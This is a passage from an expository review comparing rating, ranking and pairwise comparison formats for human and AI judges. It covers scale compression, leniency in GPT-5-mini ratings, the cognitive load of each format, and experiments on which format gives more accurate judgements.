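Applying the same m and k to all the items also leaves their order unchanged, since an item with a higher impression still gets a higher score. But the gaps between scores shrink, which makes the order easier to lose. Suppose again that m is 5 and k is 0.5, and the judge has to answer in whole numbers. Impressions of 6.2 and 7.4 would become 6 and 7 without hedging. With hedging, they become 5.6 and 6.2, which both round to 6.

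Random variation in how people choose a number has a similar effect. If each final score contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, a pair of items 4 points apart comes out in the right order about 99.8% of the time. Hedging with k = 0.5 reduces the gap to 2 points, and the order is then right about 92% of the time. A reward model trained on the scores would learn the smaller gap too. The noise may also be larger between the extremes of the scale, where hedging puts the scores. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), a guide to having people evaluate language models, cites research on recommendation systems in which people repeated their very high and very low ratings more consistently than those in between.

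The order can also change without any rounding or extra noise, if the judge is more certain about some items than others. Imagine a judge who knows little about tax law and a lot about cooking. An answer about tax gives an impression of 9, but the judge applies k = 0.25 because the impression is so uncertain. An answer about cooking gives an impression of 7, with k = 0.8. The scores are

- Tax: 5 + 0.25 × (9 − 5) = 6
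- Cooking: 5 + 0.8 × (7 − 5) = 6.6

The cooking answer now comes first. This reversal is reasonable because, if the qualities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, there is a 62% chance that the cooking answer is better.

Asking for a ranking doesn't necessarily undo the reversal, because a judge who ranks the answers by the same hedged estimates will still put cooking first. Ranking removes the compression of the scale but not the uncertainty that led the judge to hedge.

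A judge who ranked by raw impressions would have the opposite problem, placing too many tax answers at both the top and the bottom. With the numbers above, about 16% of tax answers would give an impression of 9 or more, compared with 4% of cooking answers, even if the two groups were equally good. *Decision System Engineering* lists among its standard effects that small units fill both ends of a ranking when their results are noisier. Hedging reverses the pattern, so cooking answers take most of the places at both ends. This is better for someone who wants the highest expected quality, but it makes it hard for an excellent answer on an unfamiliar subject to come first.

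People may not use the same estimate for scores and orders. Yoo, Escobedo and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects*, asked 600 people to order images by how many dots they contained and then guess the number in each. Half made their guesses one image at a time in a new random order. For sets of six images, the order implied by these guesses only weakly matched the order they had given earlier, with a median rank correlation of 0.28. They may have used different estimates, or the same kind of estimate with fresh noise each time.

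Ranking clearly helps when the judge learns more after giving the scores. In many competitions, judges have to score each performance before the next one starts. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, point out that early scores tend to be conservative because the judges don't yet know how good the field is. Suppose that a judge wants each score to show the performer's final position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If performers appear in random order, the best estimate for someone who is rth from the bottom among the first t is r/(t + 1). Here is how the judge would score four invented skaters:

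| Skater, in order of appearance | Place so far | Score | True final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1st of 1 | 0.50 | 1st |
| Bea | 2nd of 2 | 0.33 | 4th |
| Clara | 2nd of 3 | 0.50 | 3rd |
| Dora | 2nd of 4 | 0.60 | 2nd |

Dora gets the highest score, although the judge knows that Anna skated better. Each score was the best choice available at the time, but a ranking at the end would put Anna first. A similar effect may partly explain why researchers have found that, in real figure skating, performing one position later raises a skater's final percentile by about 2% on average.

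An analyst can also correct the order afterwards by treating each score as a place among the skaters so far and inserting the skaters one by one. Bea's 0.33 puts her below Anna, Clara's 0.50 puts her between them, and Dora's 0.60 puts her between Clara and Anna, which gives the true order. Wang and Pananjady developed a method of this kind that allows for noise. In simulations and on scores from online workers, it often produced a more accurate order than sorting by the reported scores.

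### What reduces the bias

An organisation can tell judges how many items should get each score, which is called a forced distribution. Some employers use a softer version that only recommends the shares. A forced distribution guarantees a wide spread of scores, but it doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Suppose a fifth of the items deserve each score from 1 to 5 and the judge has no idea which are which. Giving every item a 3 produces an average error of 1.2 points, while spreading the scores evenly at random raises it to 1.6. A forced distribution also gives someone a 1 even if everyone in the group is excellent.

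Another option is an anchored scale, which explains what each score means. Anchors have a mixed record with human raters. According to *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*, a 1980 review by Landy and Farr covered many formats for job performance scales and found no clear evidence that one was better than the others. Landy and Farr even called for a halt to research on scale formats.

Rilke and Sliwka tested anchors on GPT-5-mini with two five-point scales. One had labels from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", with "Meets Expectations" in the middle. The other defined each score as a fifth of the group, from the worst 20% (1) to the best 20% (5).

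The model first rated the chief executives of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. With ordinary labels, it gave about 60% of them a 3. With the other scale, it used the middle less, but placed only 0.2% of the executives in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next fifth, when each should have held 20%. Rilke and Sliwka suggest the model learned this leniency from human writing about business leaders.

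The same scale worked much better for the workers in the typing experiment. With ordinary labels, the model gave 56.5% of the workers the middle score. When the scores stood for fifths of the group, both the clustering and the leniency disappeared. The model had the same information about the workers each time, so uncertainty can't explain the clustering under the ordinary labels. A more likely reason is that the model had no standard for how good a result had to be to exceed expectations. The prompt did include the average and standard deviation of the workers' results, which is what a judge needs to place someone in the right fifth. The prompt for the chief executives contained no such figures.

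Judging several items together can also help. Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write job applications at five levels of quality. A separate copy of the model then rated them without being shown the intended level. The table shows the average difference between the rating and the intended level.

| Applications rated together | Ordinary labels | Labels defined as fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
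| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Rating five applications at once reduced the error by roughly a quarter to a third. Defining the labels as fifths made little difference to the error, although it did reduce compression. One extra level of quality raised the rating by 0.82 points with these labels and by 0.73 points with the ordinary ones. Scores that are more spread out are therefore not always more accurate. Some of the remaining error may have arisen because the model that wrote the applications did not always produce the intended level of quality.

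Joint rating did not have a consistent effect on leniency. In groups of five with ordinary labels, the average rating rose by 0.21 points for the chief executives and fell by 0.27 for the applications. These results come from one small model, but Rilke and Sliwka note that earlier research on people also found that comparative evaluations were more spread out and more accurate.

Asking only for comparisons removes a judge's leniency and compression if these affect all the items equally. Ranking prevents a judge from placing every item in the middle, as they could by rating each one a 4. But the ranks always add up to the same total, which is 10 for four items ranked 1 to 4, so one item can move up only if another moves down. Sung and Wu point out that this can make two positively related qualities look negatively related, and that it rules out many common statistical methods.

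Sung and Wu propose a format that records scores and order together. People drag all the items onto a single line and adjust them until the arrangement looks right, but may not put two in the same place. Each item's score is its distance from the left end as a fraction of the line's length. In Sung and Wu's simulations and experiments, the format improved reliability and reduced the effect of response styles. A cautious person can still bunch the items around the middle, but their order is preserved because nearby positions aren't rounded to the same score.

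Comparisons can also reduce leniency. Dery tested this in a university course where students graded one another's presentations. Each student scored the projects and also compared them in pairs, which produced a complete ranking without ties. The median score determined a project's grade, and the rankings broke ties between equal medians. The system significantly reduced grade inflation.

Only more information about an item can reduce a judge's need to hedge, and none of these formats provides it. In the typing experiment, supervisors saw one page out of ten, and the best k was about 0.53. It would have been about 0.7 with two random pages and about 0.9 with five.

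## The mental effort of rating and ranking

Choosing a number or sorting a list takes time and attention that judges could otherwise use to study the items. Whether rating or ranking takes more effort depends mainly on the number of items, whether the judge can see them all at once, and how long each one takes to read or watch.

### What a judge has to do

To rate an item, a judge forms an impression of it, recalls a standard and picks the number that fits. The standard has to stay the same from one item to the next, but the judge can forget each item after scoring it. Ranking requires no scale, but the judge has to keep the items in view or in memory long enough to compare them.

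Memory can make ranking difficult. Kemp and Grace (2014), in *How do people order stimuli?*, give the example of someone who saw three people yesterday and now has to place a fourth in order of height. Remembering only who was taller than whom doesn't help. The observer has to recall roughly how tall each person was, which amounts to a rating, so remembering estimated heights from the start would have been easier.

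Ranking also takes more judgements than rating as the list grows. Eight items need 8 ratings but form 28 pairs. An efficient judge can skip many of those pairs, but no method can guarantee a complete order with fewer than 16 comparisons. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, and 15 comparisons with two possible answers each can distinguish at most 32,768 of them.

| Items | Ratings | Possible pairs | Comparisons needed to sort them, in the worst case |
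|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 22 |
| 25 | 25 | 300 | at least 84 |

With three items, rating and pairwise comparison require the same number of judgements. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators either scored three AI outputs or compared the three pairs they formed, and the dataset contains 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons.

Judges can also save work by sorting items into rough groups first. Kemp and Grace illustrate this with a shuffled pack of cards. Ordering the pack by searching for the first card, then the second, and so on requires looking at a card about 689 times on average. Dividing the pack into suits first and then ordering each suit takes about 234 looks.

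### Ordering many items

Kemp and Grace tested how these demands affect speed by having 32 people judge the lengths of lines printed on cards. In one session, participants ranked the lines from shortest to longest. In another, they estimated how much of the card's label each line covered, from 0% to 100%. They judged sets of 10 and 25 lines. Sometimes all the cards lay face up, and sometimes participants had to turn them over one at a time and look at each only once. They could take notes but could not move the cards. The table shows the average times in seconds.

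| Lines | Estimating | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 10, all visible | 66 | 81 |
| 10, one at a time | 78 | 172 |
| 25, all visible | 191 | 526 |
| 25, one at a time | 192 | 984 |

When the number of visible lines rose from 10 to 25, estimating took about three times as long and ordering took about 6.5 times as long. The number of possible pairs grows by a similar factor, 6.7, while the number of comparisons in an efficient sort grows by less than 4. Ordering time therefore rose roughly as it would if people checked a fixed share of all the pairs.

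The two tasks produced equally accurate orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the true order. Participants evidently took as long as they needed to get the order right. People who have a deadline or earn a fixed amount per task might make more mistakes instead of taking longer.

Participants often made estimates even when asked to rank. When all the lines were visible, more than 80% of participants ordered them directly. When they saw one line at a time, only about 15% did so, and the rest first estimated the lengths, drew the lines or sorted them into groups. In another experiment, 26 people ranked 20 photographs by artistic quality after seeing each one once. Eight ranked them directly, 12 sorted them into quality groups first, and 4 gave them marks out of 10.

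Shah and colleagues found that people do not seem to compare items by scoring each one in their heads. That may be true of two items compared side by side, but someone who ranks 20 items from memory probably relies on rough scores, and errors in those scores will carry over into the ranking.

People also tend to avoid ranking long lists if they have a choice. Kemp and Grace let 40 people report line lengths however they liked. For 10 lines, 25 people ranked them, but for 40 lines only 12 did. Another 40 people judged the 20 photographs, and only 2 chose to rank them. Half of these 40 people saw all the pictures on one screen.

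Long rankings are not always so slow. In *How Hard Is It to Rank Items in Surveys?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues had 541 people rank between 4 and 30 foods, animals or website activities by dragging them into order on screen. The first ranking in a survey took about 7 seconds plus 5 seconds per item. At that rate, ranking 25 items takes a little over two minutes, compared with almost nine minutes for 25 visible lines.

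Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Dragging items leaves the unfinished order on the screen, so people don't have to remember it. Most people already know how they feel about apples and aubergines, and nobody could check whether their order was right. Familiarity seems to matter a lot, since participants found it about as hard to rank 10 to 15 activities on a phone company's or home improvement shop's website as to rank two or three times as many animals.

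### Judging one pair at a time

Pairwise comparison avoids long lists. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert and Kucherenko, 2021) compared it with rating, using videos of an animated character that gestured while speaking. One hundred people judged how human-like the movements were. Each page contained two videos, and participants either picked the better one, with "equal" as an option, or rated both from 1 to 5.

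Participants took about 25 seconds per page to compare the videos and about 31 to rate them. Part of this difference may come from the web page, which let them play both videos at once when comparing but not when rating. Participants also agreed more when comparing. The average judgement of 12 people would have a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, where 1 is perfect.

Comparison also loses its speed advantage when there are more than two items. If two ratings take 31 seconds, rating three videos would take about 47 seconds, while comparing all three pairs would take 75. For ten videos, rating would take about two and a half minutes, and comparing all 45 pairs would take about 19 minutes.

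In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) had 600 online workers judge ten famous paintings in three ways: comparing all 45 pairs, giving each painting one to five stars, and giving each painting any positive whole number they liked. The last method, called magnitude estimation, lets a judge go higher or lower than any earlier score.

The 45 comparisons took the most time in total, but each one was quick. Magnitude estimation took by far the longest per question. Many workers wrote that they struggled to choose and adjust their own scale, because they had to remember all the numbers they had already given. Judges avoid some of this work when the scale has fixed ends.

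Checco and Demartini then showed each worker the three orders implied by the worker's own answers, without revealing which method had produced which. Leaving out ties, 243 workers thought the order from the comparisons best matched their preferences, 107 chose the one from the stars and 98 the one from magnitude estimation. Workers were more likely to favour the method they had used last, but comparisons were the most popular regardless of the sequence in which the methods were used. However, the order from the comparisons was based on 45 answers, while the others were each based on 10, so the experiment doesn't show which format gives the best results for the same amount of work.

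A comparison can even be faster than a single rating. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds on average to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. Only a handful of people took part, so the exact figures are unreliable. Comparisons are plausibly better suited to paintings than to videos, since people can take in two pictures at a glance but need time to watch a second video.

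### More and fewer points on the scale

Rating scales also differ in how much work they take. Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, had 348 people use four scales to rate films they had seen and the helpfulness of product reviews, which they had to read on the page. The table shows the average time per item in seconds.

| Scale | Films | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Like" button only | 3.1 | 13.6 |
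| Thumbs up or down | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| One to five stars | 4.1 | 16.4 |
| Slider with 100 points | 5.1 | 17.1 |

People generally took longer to rate on more detailed scales, though the overall difference between thumbs and stars could be due to chance. The slider took about 60% longer than the "like" button for films, but only about 25% longer for reviews. Most of the time spent on a review went into reading it. Rating a review took at least 10 seconds longer than rating a film, while the largest difference between scales was 3.5 seconds.

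The participants also had to click a second button whenever it turned red. They took 5.5 seconds on average to respond when using the "like" button to rate, and 5.9 to 6.1 seconds when using the other scales. So the "like" button probably demanded a little less attention, but there was no clear difference among the other three scales. People can spend longer on a more detailed scale without concentrating harder at any given moment.

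Ease of use didn't determine which scale people preferred. They liked five stars best, and the slider and the "like" button least.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Most of the results are consistent if we separate the effort of one judgement from the effort of the whole task. One comparison is usually easy, but a full set of comparisons or a ranking of a long list takes a lot of work. Having to remember the items makes ranking much harder but hardly affects rating, as the times for the hidden lines show.

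The studies also measure different things. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) asked 720 people questions such as which of four countries has the largest population. Some picked one country and others ranked all four. Some also had to predict how other participants would answer. People took longer when the prediction was more complicated, but they found all the versions about equally difficult. Researchers who only ask people how hard a task was could therefore miss a difference in how long it took.

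This is one reason for caution about *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson et al., 2025), which found no significant difference in cognitive load between the formats (p = 0.10). Fifteen technical staff at IBM wrote instructions for an AI judge, which then either scored outputs one by one or compared them in pairs. Each participant did three tasks in both formats and answered three questions about mental load after each. Load did differ significantly between tasks (p = 0.0008). Writing instructions for judging summaries was harder than writing them for judging answers to staff questions.

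With only 15 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the formats. Participants also decided when to stop, and they ran the AI judge more often when it was scoring. Most importantly, they were designing a judge, which is different work from reading and judging hundreds of outputs. Seven participants preferred scoring, four preferred comparisons, and four said it depended on the task.

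### Whether effort reduces accuracy

The studies above provide good evidence that a question's format changes the mental load, but there is much less evidence that a higher load causes errors. The common assumption that more demanding formats lead to worse judgements depends on both claims.

Mental load could cause errors by encouraging shortcuts. Sparling and Sen found that people generally spent longer on longer reviews, but length affected the time they spent least when they gave a review one or five stars. They seem to have skimmed the rest of a review once they had made up their minds. The study didn't test whether skimming made the ratings less accurate.

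Mental load could also strengthen order effects, because a judge who can't remember a whole set may give too much weight to the most recent items. The interviewers who rated candidates lower after a strong one showed an order effect, but that study did not vary their mental load, so it is an inference that a more demanding format makes such effects worse.

Fatigue is a third possibility. Sparling and Sen's participants took 12.5 seconds per item on the first page and 8.4 on the fourth. People in Sauro and colleagues' survey also ranked much faster the second time. Both groups may have become tired and careless, or they may have learned how the task worked. Wolfert and Kucherenko found no clear change in speed between the first and second halves of their short experiment. None of these studies shows how accuracy changes over a full day of judging.

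*Rating Accuracy and Cognitive Load Associated with the Distributional Assessment Model* (Vanhove, 2011) tested both parts of the assumption together, but it compared two kinds of rating and included no rankings. 201 students watched four eight-minute videos of people planning an event and rated one person's communication and teamwork in each. Some gave a single score from 1 to 4. Others estimated what percentage of the time the person had performed at each of the four levels.

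Vanhove found that students who used the percentage format reported more effort (5.4 against 4.7 on a 9-point scale) and more difficulty (3.5 against 3.2, also on a 9-point scale) than the other group. Supporters of the format had argued that it would reduce load, because people keep track of how often things happen almost automatically. In both groups, the ratings differed from those of an expert panel by an average of 0.38 points. A more detailed analysis found a small advantage for percentages when the person in the video performed consistently and a disadvantage when they didn't. Vanhove found no evidence that cognitive load explained differences in accuracy.

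Some effort may even be useful, because someone who has to divide a performance into percentages has a reason to think back over the whole video, which could offset errors caused by the harder format. The mental load in this experiment was also moderate, so the result doesn't rule out harm to judgement when someone has to rank 25 long documents.

### Long AI outputs

A judge can look at a painting in seconds but may need minutes to read a long answer from an AI system. Most of the effort then goes into reading, so the number of times a judge has to read each answer matters more than how hard it is to choose a score.

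If each answer takes 2 minutes to read, rating four answers takes 8 minutes of reading. Comparing all six pairs on separate occasions takes 24 minutes, because each answer appears in three pairs. Ranking all four at once takes 8 minutes plus any rereading. With n answers, each appears in n − 1 pairs, so separate comparisons take n − 1 times as much reading as ratings.

| Answers | Rating each one | One full ranking | Every pair separately |
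|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes plus rereading | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes plus rereading | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 8 minutes | 8 minutes plus rereading | 24 minutes |
| 8 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes plus rereading | 112 minutes |

Three answers need three ratings or three pairwise comparisons, but the comparisons take twice as much reading if the judge reads both answers in full every time. This is realistic when a different person judges each pair. One person who judges all the pairs in a row will remember some of the answers, which saves time but brings back the memory demands that separate pairs were supposed to avoid.

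A developer can also leave out some pairs. If software chooses each pair based on the earlier choices, a consistent judge needs at most five comparisons to sort four answers. That reduces the reading to at most 20 minutes, which is still two and a half times as long as rating.

A four-way ranking may be less efficient than it looks in the table, because it may resemble the task with the hidden lines. Four long answers rarely fit on one screen, so the judge has to remember the first while reading the fourth. Kemp and Grace's results suggest that many judges would give each answer a rough score as they read and then rank the answers by score. However, nobody in their experiments ranked long texts, and the time spent rereading could vary a lot between judges.

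Few studies have timed people judging AI outputs. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), annotators took 45.2 seconds to choose between two outputs and 52.8 seconds to answer on a five-point scale. A separate group of only five people used each format, so the gap may just reflect who was in each group.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to read a difficult question and two long answers and choose the better one. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, 9% longer. The researchers suggest that choosing between the answers already required careful reading and some thought about the reasons, so recording those reasons added little work.

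A developer can therefore often collect more than one kind of feedback from the same reading. Once a judge has read four answers, asking for four scores as well as a ranking might add less than a minute to a task that already takes at least eight. The scores and the ranking won't be independent, because a judge who has just ranked an answer first is unlikely to give it the lowest score, but the developer would still learn more from both than from either alone.

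## Experiments on which format is more accurate

A quicker or less biased format is an improvement only if it makes judgements more accurate, and testing this requires a standard to compare them with. The best standard is a correct answer, such as the distance between two cities. Where none exists, researchers have used experts' ratings, the same judge's later choices, or agreement between judges. Comparisons and rankings did better than scoring in many of these tests, but scoring did better in an experiment on picking the best of eight ideas.

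### Questions with correct answers

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each experiment and randomly assigned each one to either score the items or compare them in pairs. In one task, for example, scorers estimated the age of each person in ten photographs, while comparers saw the photographs two at a time and picked the older person.

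The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items scored higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. For the other two, search results and taglines, "error" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed with one another. The table's figures come from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the work. The times are medians for the whole task.

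| Task | Items | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 8 | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
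| Relevance of search results | 20 | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of taglines | 10 | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparers made fewer errors in all five tasks with correct answers, by margins of 2 to 11 percentage points. Scorers did slightly better only on taglines. Both groups were poor at judging which paragraph had more spelling mistakes, given that guessing would produce a 50% error rate. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed all the tasks except the circles and found that the two formats produced different patterns of answers (p = 0.003), but its test doesn't measure which format is more accurate.

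Comparers also finished sooner, but mainly because they answered fewer questions. The reanalysis counts 3,688 comparisons, including those derived from scores. If each comparer answered one question for every two items, 74 items and 100 workers per task would give 3,700. A single comparison therefore took about as long as a single score, and sometimes longer. For example, comparing two paragraphs took about 79 seconds, and scoring one took about 66.

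Shah and colleagues also tested both formats by combining several workers' answers. They repeatedly drew five scorers and five comparers at random and estimated each item's value from each group's answers, using Thurstone's model for the comparisons. The table shows the average squared error of these estimates and their rank correlation with the true values.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
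|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The comparers produced a better order in all three tasks and better values in two, even though they gave about half as many answers. But the distance result for scores looks doubtful. A rank correlation of 0.09 means the combined scores put only about 54% of pairs in the right order, yet individual scorers got 80% of their pairs right. The 2014 version of the paper gave individual scorers an error rate of 46%, which would fit the combined result. The 2015 version changed that figure to 20% but kept the same combined result.

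### When scores should still win

A comparison can be less noisy than a score and still be less useful, because it only indicates which item is better. Shah and colleagues worked out how much less noisy it has to be. Suppose that judges give n scores, spread evenly over d items. Each item then gets n/d scores. If the noise in one score has a variance of S, the average squared error of an item's mean score is

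S × d/n

With 10 items, 200 scores and a noise variance of 4, the error is 0.2. If judges instead make n comparisons, spread evenly over all the pairs, and the noise in one comparison has a variance of C, the error is

f × C × d/n

where f depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Since d/n appears in both formulas, the better format depends on the noise and on f, but not on the number of items or answers (as long as there are enough answers for the formulas to hold).

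Shah and colleagues could only prove wide limits for f. Under the limits in the 2014 version, comparisons are certain to be more accurate only if S is at least 80 times C, and scores only if S is less than a five-thousandth of C. Nearly every real task will lie between these values, where the limits don't determine which format is more accurate.

For a large set of items that are all close in quality, the usual large-sample approximation gives f = π/4, or about 0.79. If people compared two items by scoring both in their heads and subtracting, the noise of the two scores would add up, so C would be 2S. The error from comparisons would then be 0.79 × 2, or about 1.6 times the error from scores. Comparisons are more accurate only if C is less than about 1.27 times S, which requires people to judge a difference more precisely than they could by subtracting two scores.

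The spelling task fits this reasoning. People who compared made almost as many errors as people who scored, so comparing can't have been much less noisy, and the scores gave slightly better estimates of the values. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers in both formats on items with known values, estimating the noise in each format, and then choosing one.

### Picking the best idea

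Companies that run innovation contests often need to find only the best few entries. *Scoring vs. Ranking* (Cui, Shijith Kumar and Gonçalves, 2019) used an online experiment to compare how likely the two formats were to select the highest-quality ideas. Some people scored each idea, for example from 0 to 10, and others ranked all the ideas by quality.

With eight ideas, scoring was better than ranking. This was true even when rankers could give ties, so they did worse for some reason other than having to separate ideas they considered equal. With only three ideas, the two formats were about equally successful.

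The researchers also gave some participants additional information, which significantly improved the rankers' results but made no difference to the scorers'. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to effort, which they measured by the time people took. In their model, the information is a cue that directs people's effort when they evaluate the ideas.

This experiment is the strongest evidence against the view that relative judgements are always more accurate.

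### Expert ratings as the standard

There is no objective record of how well an employee communicates, so researchers who study performance ratings usually check their accuracy against experts' ratings. In *Rating accuracy, leniency, and rater perceptions when using the RPM and BARS* (Feeney, Daljeet and colleagues, 2024), 152 people watched videos of individuals completing a task and assessed them in two formats. One was a behaviourally anchored scale, which describes the behaviour that corresponds to points on the scale. The other was the relative percentile method, in which the judge gives each person a percentile relative to others. Experts rated the same videos.

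The relative percentile method reduced leniency more than the anchored scale did, but lower leniency doesn't guarantee a more accurate ranking of the people rated. Participants considered the anchored scale fairer and more accurate. Their opinion is weak evidence of accuracy because people can't easily notice their own errors, though an employer may have good reason to care whether managers trust the format.

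In *Is It All Relative?*, Goffin and Olson review research on job performance, attitudes and personality, and conclude that comparative ratings have generally been more valid than absolute ones. They suggest that people may have evolved to judge others by comparing them.

The review only covers judgements that people make about themselves or others, and an evolved talent for comparing people might not help anyone compare essays or chatbot answers. It is also mostly about two kinds of rating. A comparative rating is still a value on a scale, but the scale refers explicitly to other people. Evidence for comparative ratings therefore supports giving judges a reference point, which is different from asking them to rank.

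Which format is more accurate also depends on how accuracy is measured. *Can Performance-Feedback Accuracy Be Improved?* (Goffin and Jelley, 2001) mentions earlier research in which broad, comparative assessments seemed to have the highest "differential accuracy". This measures how well a judge captures each person's particular strengths and weaknesses. Suppose Ann deserves a 3 for planning and a 4 for communication, and Ben deserves a 4 and a 3. A manager who gives Ann 5 and 6 and Ben 6 and 5 has perfect differential accuracy, even though every score is two points too high. These scores are good enough for advising Ann and Ben on what to improve, but not for deciding whether either meets a fixed standard.

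### The judge's own later choices

For matters of taste, researchers can check which format better predicts the same person's later choices. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton et al., 2019), 389 people judged the attractiveness of 30 faces. Each participant rated every face from 1 to 9 and picked the most and least attractive face in 30 sets of five. About half started with each format. Afterwards, everyone ranked six sets of three faces they had already judged.

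Best-worst choices predicted all six rankings better than ratings did, by margins far too large to be due to chance. To show the size of the advantage, we converted the published results into probabilities. Three faces have six possible orders, so a random guess has a 17% chance of being right. A model based on a participant's ratings typically assigned a probability of about 27% to the order the participant chose, compared with about 31% for a model based on their best-worst choices.

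Burton and colleagues acknowledge that ranking three faces resembles best-worst choice more than it resembles rating, which may have favoured best-worst choice. Best-worst choice also collected more data on each face. Participants answered 30 questions in each format, but they rated each face only once and saw it in five best-worst sets. Each best-worst answer also gives the order of seven of the ten pairs in a set of five faces. Five ratings of each face might have predicted the rankings just as well.

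Burton and colleagues ran two more studies to avoid using a ranking as the standard. Each person used only one format and repeated the task at least three days later.

| Judgement | People (best-worst, rating) | Faces | Consistency, best-worst | Consistency, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | 166, 166 | 30 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Trustworthiness | 95, 107 | 31 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Consistency here is the average correlation between a person's first and second sets of scores. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had found a similar advantage with words and phrases. A judge whose scores change a lot within a week can't be very accurate about a quality that stayed the same, though a consistent judge can also be inaccurate.

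The advantage of best-worst choice was much smaller for group averages. In the first study, the average ratings and best-worst scores of the 30 faces correlated at 0.99, so either format would have shown which faces people generally find attractive. With eight judges, the group's distinctiveness scores had a reliability of 0.70 for best-worst choice and 0.66 for ratings. By the standard formula for adding judges, about ten raters would have matched eight people making best-worst choices. With 50 judges, the reliabilities were 0.95 and 0.93.

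Averaging also helped in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*. The eight participants used the scale in noticeably different ways, but their average ratings put the captions in almost the right order. A less noisy format is therefore most useful when only a few people judge each item.

### Agreement between grant reviewers

Funding agencies can't know in advance which research will succeed, so studies of grant review mostly measure whether reviewers agree. According to *A new approach to grant review assessments*, the US National Institutes of Health tells reviewers not to compare applications, while some other funders include a ranking step.

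Between 2014 and 2017, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research had reviewers both rate and rank grant applications. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) analysed all 3,156 applications to one of its programmes. In the first stage, usually five reviewers assessed each applicant's record. New reviewers then assessed the research plans of the best 1,096 applications in a second stage. Reviewers graded each application on several criteria, and these grades were used to calculate a total score and a provisional ranking of each reviewer's applications. The reviewer then adjusted the ranking and broke any ties.

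Tamblyn and colleagues measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that reviewers agree perfectly:

| Stage | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's record | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Research plan | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Rankings were more reliable in both stages, especially the second. The applications that reached the second stage were probably more alike and so harder to tell apart. Three quarters of the second-stage reviewers had given at least two applications the same score and had to decide between them.

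However, the study doesn't show that comparing applications made the reviewers more consistent. The agency converted each reviewer's order into percentiles, which removes differences in leniency. If one reviewer gives three applications 60, 70 and 80 and another gives them 80, 90 and 100, converting both sets to ranks makes them identical, even though neither reviewer compared the applications. The study compared the final ranks with the original scores, so the improvement could come from this conversion, from the reviewers' adjustments, or from both. Since every reviewer scored the applications first, the study also can't show how they would have ranked them without scoring them.

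Percentiles are hard to compare when reviewers read different applications. Second place scores 80% among five applications but 91.7% among twelve, and second place in a strong group may be a greater achievement than first place in a weak one. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that the unequal numbers of applications per reviewer reduced the reliability of the first-stage ranking only from 0.60 to 0.59.

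One result does support the idea that ratings depend more on a judge's internal standard than rankings do. In the first stage, each extra year of reviewers' average experience reduced the variance between their ratings by about 10%, but experience made no clear difference to agreement in the rankings.

Tamblyn and colleagues also conclude that ranking was less biased, but the evidence for this is mixed. They compared applicants with similar publication records. In the first stage, women scored lower than men by about 0.15 standard deviations when rated and about 0.09 when ranked. The difference between the formats is small, and the gap in ranks could be due to chance. In the second stage, early-career researchers scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower in both formats. Publication records are also an imperfect measure of merit, especially for people who have just started.

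### Agreement on priorities

Agreement between the formats is an even weaker standard, because both can be wrong, but it shows whether the choice of format would change a decision. *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey* (Del Grande and Kaczorowski, 2023) tested this in a randomised trial. A Delphi survey has several rounds, and participants see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again. The 36 participants were patients and clinicians in Quebec who had to agree on priorities for treating heart disease in primary care, such as being able to get an appointment at short notice.

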